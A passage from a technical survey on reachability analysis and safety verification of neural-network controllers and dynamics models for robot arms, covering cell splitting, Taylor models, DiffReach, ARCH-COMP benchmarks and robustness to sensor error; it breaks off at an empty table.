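More importantly, the uniform grid was much finer than the safety test required. It had 128 cells per joint, each less than half a degree wide, while the 2017 paper had proved safety with cells nearly five times as wide, so 729 cells were enough. An engineer who wants a tight output box does benefit from the twentyfold reduction in bound computations. But someone who only wants to know whether the network is safe could compare each cell's bound with the safe box instead of the simulated box. That test should be able to stop sooner than either method, because the computed output box is at least 1.8 units from the safe box's edges on every side.

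If both papers used the same network, the same margin implies that the coarse 2017 estimate, from 121 cells, overshot the true set by more than 1.8 units on at least one side. That is about a seventh of the output box's width.

### Splitting the worst cell first

The simulation-guided method eventually splits every cell whose output bound extends beyond the simulated box, but in no useful order. If the program has to stop early, it may have split cells that extend only slightly beyond the box and left the worst one whole. Everett and colleagues' greedy method, GSG, always splits the cell whose output bound extends farthest beyond the box. That cell determines the edge of the estimate, so splitting any other cell would not move that edge.

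The order in which cells are split matters only when time is limited, because both rules would split the same cells if they had the same bounds, target and tolerance and enough time to finish.

Everett and colleagues also let the user choose what to estimate. For a convex hull, the program measures how far each cell's bound extends beyond the hull of the sampled outputs. For a single lower bound, it considers only the lower side.

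Their adaptive version, AGSG, is designed to avoid splitting the middle of the input set. It starts from the sampled input whose output is closest to the centre of the simulated region and gradually grows a cell around it while the cell's output bound stays inside that region. This cell needs no further work, so the program divides the rest of the input set into up to four rectangles and continues with the greedy method. Everett and colleagues describe this division only for two inputs and leave more inputs to future work. Cutting a box out of a larger box leaves at most two pieces per input, so an arm with seven joints would start with up to 14 boxes.

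The test used the 2-5-2 arm network over the same range of angles, with the convex hull as the target and a two-second limit. The baseline was the older simulation-guided rule with interval bounds. Replacing only the splitting rule reduced the error by 80%. Also replacing the interval bounds with CROWN's linear bounds cut the remaining error by about 80%, for a total reduction of 96%.

Part of the 80% probably comes from changing the target from a box to the hull. The older rule stops refining a cell once its bound is inside the simulated box, even if the bound extends well beyond the hull. For the 0.6 m and 0.4 m arm, the space between the hull and the box is 0.268 m², which is more than the area the hand can reach. The older rule does not remove excess in that space, but an error measured on the hull includes all of it.

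A second test used a random network with 50 ReLU neurons. In two seconds, GSG reached an error of 1.8% with 280 cells and AGSG reached the same error with 275, so the adaptive start made almost no difference. Judging by the improvements that Everett and colleagues report, the older rule's error was about 9% with CROWN and 36% with interval bounds. On a ReLU version of the arm network, GSG with CROWN matched the older method's accuracy in about a fifth of the computing time.

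But the greedy rule does not always give the smaller error. Everett and colleagues also compared the two rules in the earlier tests on random networks, which allowed 100 bound computations per network. The table gives the errors with CROWN's bounds for networks with two inputs and two outputs, averaged over ten networks of each kind.

| Network | Target | Older rule | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
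| One hidden layer | Lower bounds | 0.0013 | 0.0035 |
| One hidden layer | Box | 0.012 | 0.053 |
| One hidden layer | Convex hull | 0.109 | 0.067 |
| Several hidden layers | Lower bounds | 0.00016 | 0.00005 |
| Several hidden layers | Box | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Several hidden layers | Convex hull | 0.19 | 0.17 |

On the shallow networks, the older rule performed better for lower bounds and boxes, and its box error was less than a quarter of the greedy rule's. The greedy rule performed better for hulls, and for every target on the deeper networks. With interval bounds, it performed better in every case, though often only slightly. A greedy rule optimizes only the next step, so it isn't guaranteed to be best over 100 steps. Each average also covers only ten networks, so one or two unusual ones could shift the result.

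For the arm, greedy splitting with linear bounds is clearly better than the 2020 method if the target is a convex hull. The evidence is weaker if the target is a box, as in the original safety test, because the older rule did best on the networks most like the arm's.

### Polygons with four or sixty sides

To test their ReachLipBnB method on the arm, Entesari and colleagues kept the same range of angles but trained a new network on 10,000 examples, with 50 hidden neurons instead of five.

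They chose the directions for the polygon's sides in two ways. Each side requires one branch-and-bound search. First, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points is most and least spread out, to sampled outputs. This gave four directions and therefore a rectangle tilted to fit the reachable set. Second, they used 60 evenly spaced directions.

Running 60 searches instead of four, one per direction, can make the estimate of a round set much tighter. The smallest square around a disc has 27% more area than the disc, while the smallest regular polygon with 60 sides has only about 0.1% more. With 60 directions, nearly all the remaining error comes from the tolerance of the searches or from dents in the reachable set that no convex shape can match.

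Entesari and colleagues show the polygons for the arm but give no running times or errors for it, and their timing tables are for another system. Their network also differs from the earlier one, so the test shows that the method can handle the arm problem but not whether it is faster or tighter than greedy splitting. The groups did not all use the same network, target and measure, so the arm is more a shared test problem than a fixed benchmark.

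### Bounding only the edge of the input set

Manganaris and colleagues describe the papers by Xiang and colleagues as early work on reachability for neural networks. Later tools handle much larger networks, including recurrent and image-segmentation ones. One later idea again concerns the same kind of small problem and would suit the arm well.

*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes bounding the network's outputs only on the edge of the input set. The network stretches and bends the input square like a rubber sheet. If the sheet never folds or flattens, its edge remains the edge of the result, and everything else lies within it. So if the safe region has no holes and contains every output from the edge, it contains all the outputs.

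The program must first prove that there are no folds. It computes the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of the slopes of each output with respect to each input. The determinant is the factor by which the network enlarges or shrinks a small patch of inputs. If interval arithmetic shows that the determinant is never zero on the input set, no patch collapses and there is no fold. This check requires a smooth activation function such as tanh, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

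Liang and colleagues tested the edge method on the random 2-5-2 network whose weights Xiang and colleagues published in 2017, rather than on the arm network. The grid method needed 10,000 cells over the whole input square to prove the safety property, while the edge method needed 400.

They did not test the arm network, but the arm's own formula meets the condition. Its determinant is

l1 × l2 × sin θ2

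which is zero only when the arm is straight or folded back on itself. In the benchmark, θ2 stays between 60° and 120°, so the determinant never falls below 0.87 × l1 × l2. A network that imitates the arm closely should have no folds either, although the program would have to check this for each network, especially outside the working zone.

Even when a network has folds in some places, the program can skip the interior cells where it proves there are none. In one example, Liang and colleagues divided the input square into 40,000 cells and ruled out folds in 31,473 of them, which left 9,071 cells to bound, including some at the edge. In an extended version of the work, *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023), one proof took 35.6 seconds by this method, including 10.4 seconds to check for folds, compared with 47.3 seconds for bounding the whole set.

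The extended version also relaxes the condition so that a network can have fewer outputs than inputs, as a model of a seven-joint arm would. It is sufficient that no layer is wider than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function always increases. The 2-5-2 arm network does not meet these requirements because it widens from two inputs to five neurons. The method can still start from the five neurons, by computing a box that contains their possible values and passing only the faces of that box to the output. On two small random networks of the required shape, this approach gave output ranges that were on average 6 to 11% narrower than those from plain interval propagation.

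### From two joints to seven

The two-joint results are encouraging, since every method above handles the problem in seconds. Industrial arms usually have six or seven joints, however, and a uniform grid has

(range of each joint / width of a cell)^(number of joints)

cells, with the ratio rounded up to a whole number. The next table applies this formula to the three grids used on the benchmark, keeping the range of 60° per joint.

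| Joints | Radius 0.05 (11 cells per joint) | Radius 0.02 (27 cells per joint) | 2020 grid (128 cells per joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 729 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 19,683 | 2.1 million |
| 6 | 1.8 million | 387 million | 4.4 × 10^12 |
| 7 | 19 million | 10.5 billion | 5.6 × 10^14 |

The uniform grid of 2020 took about 0.27 milliseconds per cell. At that speed, the grid that proved the two-joint network safe would take 0.2 seconds for two joints, 29 hours for six and 33 days for seven. The finest grid would take about 4,800 years for seven joints. The estimates for six and seven joints are probably too low, because a larger arm needs a larger network. Each additional joint also adds to the uncertainty within a cell, so the cells might have to be smaller.

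Each added joint multiplies the middle column by 27, so a computer 729 times as fast can handle only two more joints in the same time. Bounding only the edge of the input set helps less as the number of joints grows. With k cells per joint and n joints, the edge has about 2n × k^(n−1) cells, or 2n/k of the full grid. For k = 27, this fraction rises from 15% for two joints to 52% for seven, which leaves 5.4 billion cells to bound.

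Adaptive splitting avoids many cells, but the published tests on it use networks with few inputs. Everett and colleagues tried networks with four inputs and ten outputs. After 100 bound computations, greedy splitting with CROWN still had an average box error of 552. Because this error measures volume in ten dimensions, it is equivalent to a box whose sides are each only about 1.9 times as long as they should be, compared with about nine times without splitting. For the shallow networks with two inputs and two outputs, the same number of computations gave sides only about 3% too long.

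Sampling has the same difficulty when the aim is to estimate the whole set and not just most of it. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of independent random samples needed for a Hausdorff distance of r grows at least as fast as 1/r^n, where n is the number of state variables. Halving r then takes 2^n times as many samples. The bound holds for every method of estimating the set from the samples.

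They also measured the effect on simulated arms with two, three and four joints. Each joint adds two state variables, its angle and its speed. Their reported rates of improvement imply that halving the error took about 12 times as many random samples for two joints, 27 times for three and 65 times for four. For a method that actively searches for extreme outputs, the factors were lower, at about 7, 13 and 23. The growth was slower than the worst-case formula allows, though the experiment was not meant to test that formula.

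All these counts assume a wide input set, which affects them more than any of the improvements in splitting. The benchmark lets each joint range over 60°, which suits a general check of a network's predictions during normal use. If a sensor measures each joint to within ±1°, the range is only 2° per joint. A cell of radius 0.02 radians covers ±1.15°, so a single cell contains the whole input set, even for seven joints. If the bound for that cell is too loose, halving the range of every joint gives 128 cells, and halving again gives 16,384, the number that took 4.43 seconds in 2020.

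Calculations for arms with many joints are feasible when the uncertainty is small. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computes reachable sets for a simulated planar arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. It starts from an uncertainty of only ±0.1 radians per second in the joint speeds and follows the arm for 100 steps of 0.01 seconds each. A grid with 27 cells per joint would instead need about 2 × 10^14 cells for the joint angles alone. The paper notes that, for systems of this size, the tightness of the result depends increasingly on the system's structure and on refinements such as splitting.

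## Computations over many time steps: learned controllers and dynamics

A robot arm's controller often runs dozens of times a second, and each command changes the state it measures next. To prove that the arm stays clear of an obstacle for a whole second, an engineer has to follow the set of possible states through every time step rather than bound the network's output only once. Any overestimate of that set at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

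### The closed-loop algorithm

The 2020 paper by Xiang and colleagues gives the standard model. A network needs time to compute, so it issues commands only at fixed sampling times, and the machine holds each command until the next one arrives. In between, the state x follows a differential equation, where u is the held command:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

The algorithm repeats four steps in every control period:

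1. Start with a set that contains every state the machine could be in at the sampling time.
2. Bound the network's output over that set. This gives a set of possible commands.
3. Hold the command constant and enclose every motion that can follow during the control period.
4. Use the enclosure at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

The proof is by induction. If the starting set contains every possible state and the enclosure contains every state that can follow, then the next starting set also contains every possible state. The enclosures in step 3 must cover the whole period, because an arm can collide with an obstacle between two sampling times and be clear of it at both.

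Whether a controller meets its requirements can depend on how often it updates its commands. In an annual comparison of tools for verifying neural-network controllers, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum within its limits on time when the motor holds each command for 0.05 seconds (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). A fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same controller misses the deadline.

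With early methods, tighter bounds took longer to compute. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) used an optimization problem that gave looser bounds than the tightest earlier method but was much faster to solve. They used some of the time saved to partition the input set, which more than made up for the looser bounds. Their method also allows for noise in the measurements and the motion.

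### The wrapping effect

The simplest way to run the algorithm is to store each set as an axis-aligned box. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to compute such a box for one step of a closed loop and then repeat the calculation. The resulting boxes are correct, but they can grow very quickly.

Suppose the true set of states is a square that turns by 45° at each step without changing size. This is a fair model of a swinging joint, whose angle and speed trace out a circle when plotted against each other. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides 1.41 times as long as the square's. The next step turns the whole box, including corners that the machine cannot reach, so the box around the result must be larger still. After ten steps, this growth, called the wrapping effect, has made the box's sides 32 times as long as the original square's and its area 1,024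 times as large, while the true set has stayed the same size.

The sides grow more when the steps are shorter. A turn of θ (up to 90°) lengthens them by a factor of cos θ + sin θ, so one full circle lengthens them by a factor of 16 in steps of 45° and 319 in steps of 5°. A controller that acts more often may therefore improve the real machine but make the proof harder. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a cart balances a pole for ten seconds and its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in all. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most of the tools fail because of this high frequency. The tool CORA proved the property, but only for starting ranges 40% as wide as the benchmark specifies.

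Partitioning helps, but it takes a lot of computation because small boxes grow by the same factor as large ones. In the example, the width of each cell's box doubles every two steps. Keeping the same accuracy for two more steps therefore requires cells half as wide, and four times as many.

A better remedy is to store the tilted shape. Any parallelogram can be written as

x = c + Az

where c is its centre, A is a matrix and each component of z lies between −1 and 1. Rotating the set by a matrix R gives Rc + RAz, which is exact, so no new box is necessary.

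### Taylor models and the link between state and command

Boxes also lose the link between the state and the command. Suppose a joint has an angle error x, and its controller commands a speed of u = −2x and holds it for 0.1 seconds. The new error is x + 0.1u = 0.8x, so the error shrinks by a fifth in each period. But if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds u between −2 and 2, and x + 0.1u between −1.2 and 1.2. It allows for x = 1 together with u = 2, although the controller would command u = −2 at x = 1. After ten periods the true error is at most 0.11, but the computed limit is 6.2.

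Linear bounds on the network preserve the dependence of its output u on the current error x. If they guarantee that u is within 0.05 of −2x, then the new error is within 0.005 of 0.8x. After ten periods, the computed bound on the error is 0.13.

The equations of motion need similar treatment, and many tools use Taylor models for this. A Taylor model of a function f on a set consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, the remainder, such that

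f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the set

For example, if x is between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x lies in x + [−0.021, 0.021]. If a later step subtracts x from sin x, the Taylor model gives a result within ±0.021, while plain intervals give ±0.98. The pull of gravity on a link depends on a sine like this one.

To follow a motion over time, the tools use the fact that the solution of dx/dt = f(x) satisfies

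x(t) = x(0) + the integral of f(x(s)) from s = 0 to s = t

Putting a guess for x into the right-hand side gives a better guess, a procedure called Picard iteration. Take dx/dt = −x, with a starting value x0 between 0.9 and 1.1, over 0.1 seconds. The constant guess x0 leads to the polynomial x0(1 − t). To find a remainder that is guaranteed to be large enough, the program does the following:

1. It guesses a remainder, say [−0.01, 0.01].
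2. It puts x0(1 − t) plus this remainder through the integral. The result differs from x0(1 − t) by between −0.001 and 0.0065.
3. This range lies inside the guess, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution lies inside it too. If the range had stuck out, the program would have tried a wider guess.

A second pass narrows the remainder to about [−0.0007, 0.0056]. The largest true error is 0.0053.

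The remainder is a box, so wrapping still enlarges it. Tools limit this growth by rewriting the set at each step to move most of the remainder into the linear part.

### DiffReach: one form for the machine and the network

Keyi Shen and Glen Chou of the Georgia Institute of Technology built DiffReach, which they describe in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. It writes nearly everything in a single linear form:

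c + Az + I

DiffReach represents both the equations of motion and the network as a linear function plus an interval, using a degree-one Taylor model for the former and a pair of linear bounds with the same slope for the latter. CROWN normally allows the upper and lower bounds to have different slopes, but DiffReach forces the slopes to be equal. For a ReLU neuron with an input x between −1 and 1, the lower bound x/2 and the upper bound (x + 1)/2 already have the same slope, so the output lies in x/2 + [0, 1/2].

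CROWN also requires its input set to be an axis-aligned box, but the set of states is usually tilted. DiffReach therefore places a linear layer in front of the network F. The combined network computes F(c + Az + r), where z and the remainder r lie in boxes. Because the linear layer represents the tilt, DiffReach doesn't have to enclose the state set in a larger axis-aligned box before passing it to the controller.

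A full quadratic Taylor model would follow curved sets more closely, but for 40 state variables and time it would need about 34,000 second-order coefficients, compared with 1,640 slopes for the linear form. DiffReach allows only one kind of second-order term, the product of a variable and time, which keeps the arrays at a fixed, moderate size that suits a graphics processor. The program can also differentiate the whole calculation to find how a small change in any network weight would change the size of the reachable set.

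The shared form is a less clear advance than the speed and the derivatives. Shen and Chou write that earlier tools that join Taylor models to CROWN, including CROWN-Reach, typically pass only intervals between the two. But in the competition report, its developers describe CROWN-Reach as combining the two symbolically.

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with CROWN and immrax, using 128 random starting sets and a horizon of ten. On a network with random weights and three hidden layers of 96 neurons, CROWN gave slightly tighter sets because it bounds all the time steps jointly, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. On the equations of a quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach but gave much looser sets, and up to 95% of its runs ended in sets of infinite size. Shen and Chou's average for immrax excludes those runs, so it overstates immrax's performance.

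The sets DiffReach computes can also be made tighter. In one test, splitting the input set into eight cells reduced the computed set's volume by 70% and took a little over twice as long. Twenty rounds of gradient-based refinement reduced it by 80% but took about 50 times as long.

### How loose are the sets for a ten-joint arm?

The test closest to a real arm uses the ten-joint planar arm from the previous section, with slightly uncertain initial joint speeds. Shen and Chou measured the width of the arm's set of possible hand positions.

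| Method | Width in x | Width in y | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 samples | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, no splitting | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 64 cells | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
| DiffReach, 512 cells | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

Without splitting, the computed width is 1.75 times the sampled width in x and 1.96 times in y. With 512 cells, the ratios fall to 1.53 and 1.44. These ratios overstate the looseness because the samples give only a lower limit on the true widths. The 512-cell widths are proven upper limits, so the true widths lie between the sampled and 512-cell widths. The unsplit set is therefore between 14% and 75% too wide in x, and between 36% and 96% too wide in y.

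The samples probably span much less than the true widths. The hand strays farthest when nearly all ten speed errors are close to their limits in the worst combination of directions, which rarely happens by chance. If every joint affected the hand equally and the samples were uniform, 100,000 of them would typically cover only about 71% of the true width. The 512-cell set would then be 9% too wide in x and 3% too wide in y. In a real arm, the joints near the base move the hand more than those near the tip, so the samples would cover somewhat more of the true width and the 512-cell set would overestimate it by somewhat more.

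More cells would tighten the result further, since halving the range of all ten joint speeds just once takes 1,024 cells. Shen and Chou do not mention a neural network in this test. The test shows how well DiffReach handles the equations of a jointed arm, which are only one part of a closed loop with a learned controller.

The number of state variables does not seem to be the main difficulty. For a group of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables, the computed sets were on average only 1.37 times as wide in position as the sampled ones, and computing them took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. The arm is probably harder because each joint turns every link beyond it, so the errors combine through sines and cosines along the arm to the hand.

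### Growth over long horizons

Good results over a short horizon may not hold over a longer one. Shen and Chou also ran the quadrotor calculations for up to five times the usual horizon and compared the volume of each computed set with the volume that samples covered. The table gives the median ratio.

| Horizon | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics, no splitting | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
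| Learned controller, no splitting | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| Learned controller, 8 cells | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

The learned dynamics model is the easier case, because it predicts only the quadrotor's three position coordinates. The learned controller acts on the full equations of motion, which have 12 state variables. For the controller, the ratio rises from 1.9 to 18.6 without splitting, but only to 6.2 when the ranges of the three tilt angles are split into eight cells.

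The controller's results are worse than these medians suggest, because the medians exclude runs in which the computed set became infinite. This happened in 42% of the runs without splitting and 24% of those with splitting. If the 42% applies to the longest horizon, the median of all the runs would be at about the 86th percentile of the finite ones, well above 18.6. The exclusion also explains why splitting can appear to make results worse, since splitting keeps some difficult runs finite and these then count towards the median. At twice the usual horizon, for example, the ratio is 3.0 with splitting and 2.2 without.

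Volume ratios can also make a set seem looser than it is. If the volume covers all 12 state variables, a ratio of 18.6 means the sides are on average only 28% too long.

### Training networks to have small reachable sets

Because DiffReach can differentiate the size of a reachable set, Shen and Chou use that size in training. For a dynamics model, they minimize

prediction error + λ × average of log(1 + V)

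where V adds up the widths of the computed set over all state variables and time steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm stops a few enormous sets from dominating. Early in training, even moderate errors can produce huge sets over a long horizon, so training starts with one-step predictions and lengthens the horizon gradually. Over the same period, it reduces the uncertainty in the starting state from a large value to the intended one.

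They trained networks for the quadrotor and for a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and tested them on 1,000 random starting sets. The penalty made the reachable sets much smaller but the predictions or tracking slightly less accurate.

The competition results are independent evidence that such training helps. In one benchmark, a simulated robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal. The benchmark has two controllers of the same size, one trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, respectively, and a third tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the set-trained controller.

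Training of this kind can shrink a reachable set by tightening the bounds or by making the network respond less to changes in its input. In a controller, a weaker response changes how the machine actually behaves, and the proof accounts for that change. In a dynamics model, a weaker response could be dangerous, because the model might understate how fast errors grow in the real system. The machine could then leave the model's reachable sets even though they were computed correctly.

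The prediction error in the formula counteracts this, as long as λ is not too large. Shen and Chou also ran 64 states from each starting set through the true dynamics. The trained networks' reachable sets were much closer in volume to these samples than the ordinary networks' sets were. This is some evidence that the trained networks' sets are not too loose, but two sets can have similar volumes without one containing the other.

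### The double pendulum in the ARCH-COMP comparison

The 2026 competition ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on the same hardware. One benchmark, the double pendulum, closely resembles a two-joint arm. It has two 0.5 m links, each with a 0.5 kg mass at its end, and a motor at each joint. A neural network reads the two angles and two speeds and sets the motor torques. The benchmark leaves out friction and sets gravity to 1 instead of 9.8.

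At the start, each link leans between 57° and 74° from upright and turns at 1.0 to 1.3 radians per second. The organizers call the two controllers "less robust" and "more robust". All four state variables must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second with the less robust controller, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds with the more robust one. Both tests last 20 control periods.

| Tool | Less robust controller | More robust controller |
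|---|---|---|
| CORA | uncertain, 5.6 s | unsafe, 5.6 s |
| CROWN-Reach | safe, 67 s, 225 cells | unsafe, 1.2 s |
| JuliaReach | safe, 825 s, 72 cells | unsafe, 0.4 s |

The more robust controller fails when both angles and both speeds start at their upper limits, and a single run from there proves it. Proving safety takes much longer. Even the faster of the two proofs took over a minute for one second of motion, which is too slow for a robot that plans as it moves. JuliaReach has become faster since 2025, when it took 40 minutes.

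As in the two-joint kinematic benchmark, the starting set is much wider than ordinary sensor error. CROWN-Reach's cells were 3.4° wide in each angle and 0.1 radians per second wide in each speed. If sensors measured the angles to within 1° and the speeds to within 0.05 radians per second, a single cell would contain every possible starting state. CROWN-Reach averaged 0.3 seconds per cell, but it processed cells in parallel, so a single cell might take longer on its own.

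No tool was best on every benchmark. CORA gave no conclusive result for the less robust controller, but it verified a quadrotor controller in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 cells and almost an hour for the same quadrotor. JuliaReach could verify that controller only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. None of the tools has solved a spacecraft-docking benchmark in which the speed limit depends on the distance. CORA's docking simulations look stable, but its computed sets grow uncontrollably.

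### Curved sets and exact sets

CORA's quadrotor results use polynomial zonotopes, a more flexible kind of set. Like the linear form, a polynomial zonotope describes each point by variables between −1 and 1, but it can also use their products and powers, so its edges can be curved. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) keeps these sets but changes the polynomials that approximate functions such as tanh.

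A Taylor polynomial matches a function and its derivatives at one point. Raising its degree makes it accurate only within a certain distance of that point. This distance depends on the complex inputs at which the function becomes infinite, and is about 1.57 for tanh and 3.14 for the sigmoid, a similar S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Beyond it, raising the degree eventually increases the error. A Chebyshev polynomial matches the function at several points spread over the whole interval and has no such limit. For the sigmoid between −4 and 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 has an error of up to 3.46, more than three times the sigmoid's range, while the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree has an error of at most 0.00044.

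In closed loops, the advantage is much smaller. The largest starting set that the Chebyshev version could handle was between 1.02 and 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor version's, except for systems with purely polynomial equations, where the two were identical. The largest gains came with sigmoid and tanh controllers. On two simulated oscillators, the Chebyshev version changed the result from "unknown" to "proven" for certain starting sets. The Taylor version's sets blew up after 17 and 21 of the 100 steps, while the Chebyshev version completed all 100. Some of the width ratios fell from 1.33–1.38 to 1.09–1.22 once Xie and Alanwar also tightened the Taylor version's remainders.

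Robot arms would benefit mainly when they have tanh or sigmoid controllers and wide input sets. Sines and cosines have no point where they become infinite, so in theory the gain for an arm's geometry is at most a factor of two. The measured gain on a pendulum was a factor of 1.07 to 1.16. The two versions agreed to eight digits on the competition's problems with their original starting sets.

The remaining obstacle is again the wrapping effect. Xie and Alanwar's program encloses the leftover errors in an axis-aligned box at every step. With high-degree polynomials, both versions failed at about the same initial set size on one family of systems, although the true sets eventually shrank to a point. Xie and Alanwar plan to replace the box with a tilted frame. Their proofs apply to a discrete-time version of the equations, and a proof about continuous motion would need an additional error term.

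*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) can compute exact reachable sets, with no over-approximation, when both the controller and the model of the machine are recurrent ReLU networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The method adds a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative. Since n such variables allow up to 2^n combinations, the user can limit how many are used. The method then replaces some of the neurons with looser linear bounds, choosing which neurons to replace by the area of the triangle that their bounds enclose. With enough yes-or-no variables, the sets are exact and wrapping cannot occur, but the number of neurons to track grows with every time step.

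### Arms with six or seven joints

Proofs about learned controllers on full models of six- or seven-joint arms appear to be rare, and none of the 12 competition benchmarks models such an arm. The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and none sends more than six commands to the machine. A controller that sets the motor torques of a seven-joint arm would have 14 state variables as inputs and send seven commands, only slightly more than the largest numbers in the competition.

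The arm's motion is the greater problem, because the acceleration of each joint depends on the angles and speeds of the others, and the equations become very long. Splitting also takes a lot of computation, because halving the range of each of the 14 state variables gives 16,384 cells. At CROWN-Reach's average of 0.3 seconds per cell for the double pendulum, one second of motion would take about 80 minutes to compute, and each cell would take longer for the larger arm.

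The problem becomes smaller if a conventional motor controller handles the joints and the network commands only the hand's motion. In the block-pushing task, Shen and Chou describe the whole scene by the block's position and angle and the pusher's position, five numbers in all. This makes the calculation fast enough to use during planning. But the model contains no joint angles, so its reachable sets cannot show whether the arm's elbow will hit something.

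## Simulated decisions under sensing error

In most of the closed-loop calculations above, the starting state is uncertain but the controller reads every later state exactly. Real sensors have a small error in every reading. A robot that allows for this error has to choose an action acceptable for every state consistent with the reading. Loose bounds can make it choose badly.

### From a sensor specification to an input set

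An encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's angle, divides a full turn into steps. With 4,096 steps, each one covers 0.088°, so rounding leaves the true angle within 0.044° of the reading. For a 1 m arm, this error shifts the hand's calculated position by less than 1 mm.

The input set usually has to be wider than the encoder's resolution alone would require. *Control Architecture and Design for a Multi-robotic Visual Servoing System* (2025) lists backlash, friction, flexible gears and links, and heat as reasons why a joint's actual rotation differs from its measured rotation. If backlash lets the joint turn a further 0.1° either way without changing the reading, the interval grows to ±0.144° and the error at the hand to 2.5 mm.

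According to *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fixed cameras drift as their mounts shift and warm up. The paper allows for a camera rotation of up to 1° about each axis and a shift of up to 1 mm along each. A 1° rotation misplaces an obstacle 1 m in front of the camera by 17 mm sideways, while the shift adds only 1 mm. The input set for the obstacle's sideways position therefore spans about ±18 mm, plus any error in detecting the obstacle in the image.

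If the camera is on the robot's hand, its errors also depend on errors in the joint readings. The mobile robot in *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) computes the pose of its hand camera from these readings by forward kinematics, so an error in them misplaces both the arm and whatever the camera sees. An engineer can safely treat the two errors as independent, but the resulting error box includes combinations that cannot occur.

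A network's inputs can have different units and very different errors, so *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) gives each input its own error limit, which is zero for anything the robot knows exactly.

### The reading and the true state

In a closed loop, the controller acts on the reading, while the machine moves from its true state. Take the joint from the previous section, whose controller commands a speed of −2 times the distance x to the target and holds it for 0.1 seconds. Suppose the sensor reads x + e, where the error e is at most 0.1° in either direction. Then

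new x = x − 0.2(x + e) = 0.8x − 0.2e

If the joint starts within 1° of the target, it is certain to be within 0.20° after ten periods. With perfect readings, this bound would be 0.11° and would keep shrinking towards zero, but with sensing error it never falls below 0.1°.

Adding the sensor error to the starting set and then assuming perfect readings gives a limit of 0.12° after ten periods, which is too small, so the guarantee is false. Keeping separate boxes for the true state and the reading makes the limit too large. Like separate boxes for the state and the command, these allow combinations that cannot occur, and the limit grows to 1.22° after one period. The correct limit is 0.82°, because the reading is never more than 0.1° from the true state. A calculation has to track the true state and the reading together to be both safe and tight.

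### Choosing the action with the best worst case

CARRL, a method by Everett, Lütjens and How, is for robots that choose from a fixed list of actions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced an earlier version. In both versions, a network predicts a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each action a, which is the total future reward if the robot takes that action now in state s. Normally the robot takes the action with the highest Q-value at the measured state, but if the measurement is wrong, that action may be a poor one for the true state.

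The robust rule considers the whole set S of states consistent with the measurement:

choose the action a with the largest value of min Q(s, a) over all s in S

Computing the exact minimum takes too long for a moving robot, so CARRL uses a guaranteed lower bound. It applies linear bound propagation to obtain Q(s, a) ≥ c·s + d for each action. If m is the measurement and ε1, ε2, … are the error limits of the inputs, the bound over the whole box is

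c·m + d − (ε1|c1| + ε2|c2| + …)

Each input lowers the bound by its error limit times the action's sensitivity to that input. Computing these bounds for 11 actions took 1.85 milliseconds on one desktop processor, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for running the network normally.

A small example shows how a loose bound can change the choice. A robot can pass close to an obstacle or take a detour. Let x be how much nearer the obstacle is than measured, between −0.5 and 0.5 m, and suppose the network computes

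Q(pass) = 0.7 − 0.2·ReLU(x) + 0.6·ReLU(−x)

Q(detour) = 0.5

Passing is worst when the obstacle is 0.5 m nearer than measured, and its value is then 0.6. It is therefore the better action wherever the obstacle is. CARRL's linear bounds for each ReLU have the same slope above and below, here 1/2. They give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 0.5)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≥ −x/2, so

Q(pass) ≥ 0.65 − 0.4x

At x = 0.5 this is only 0.45, because the lower line for ReLU(−x) has dropped to −0.25, although a ReLU is never negative.

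| Action | True worst case | Loose bound | Bound after a cut at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
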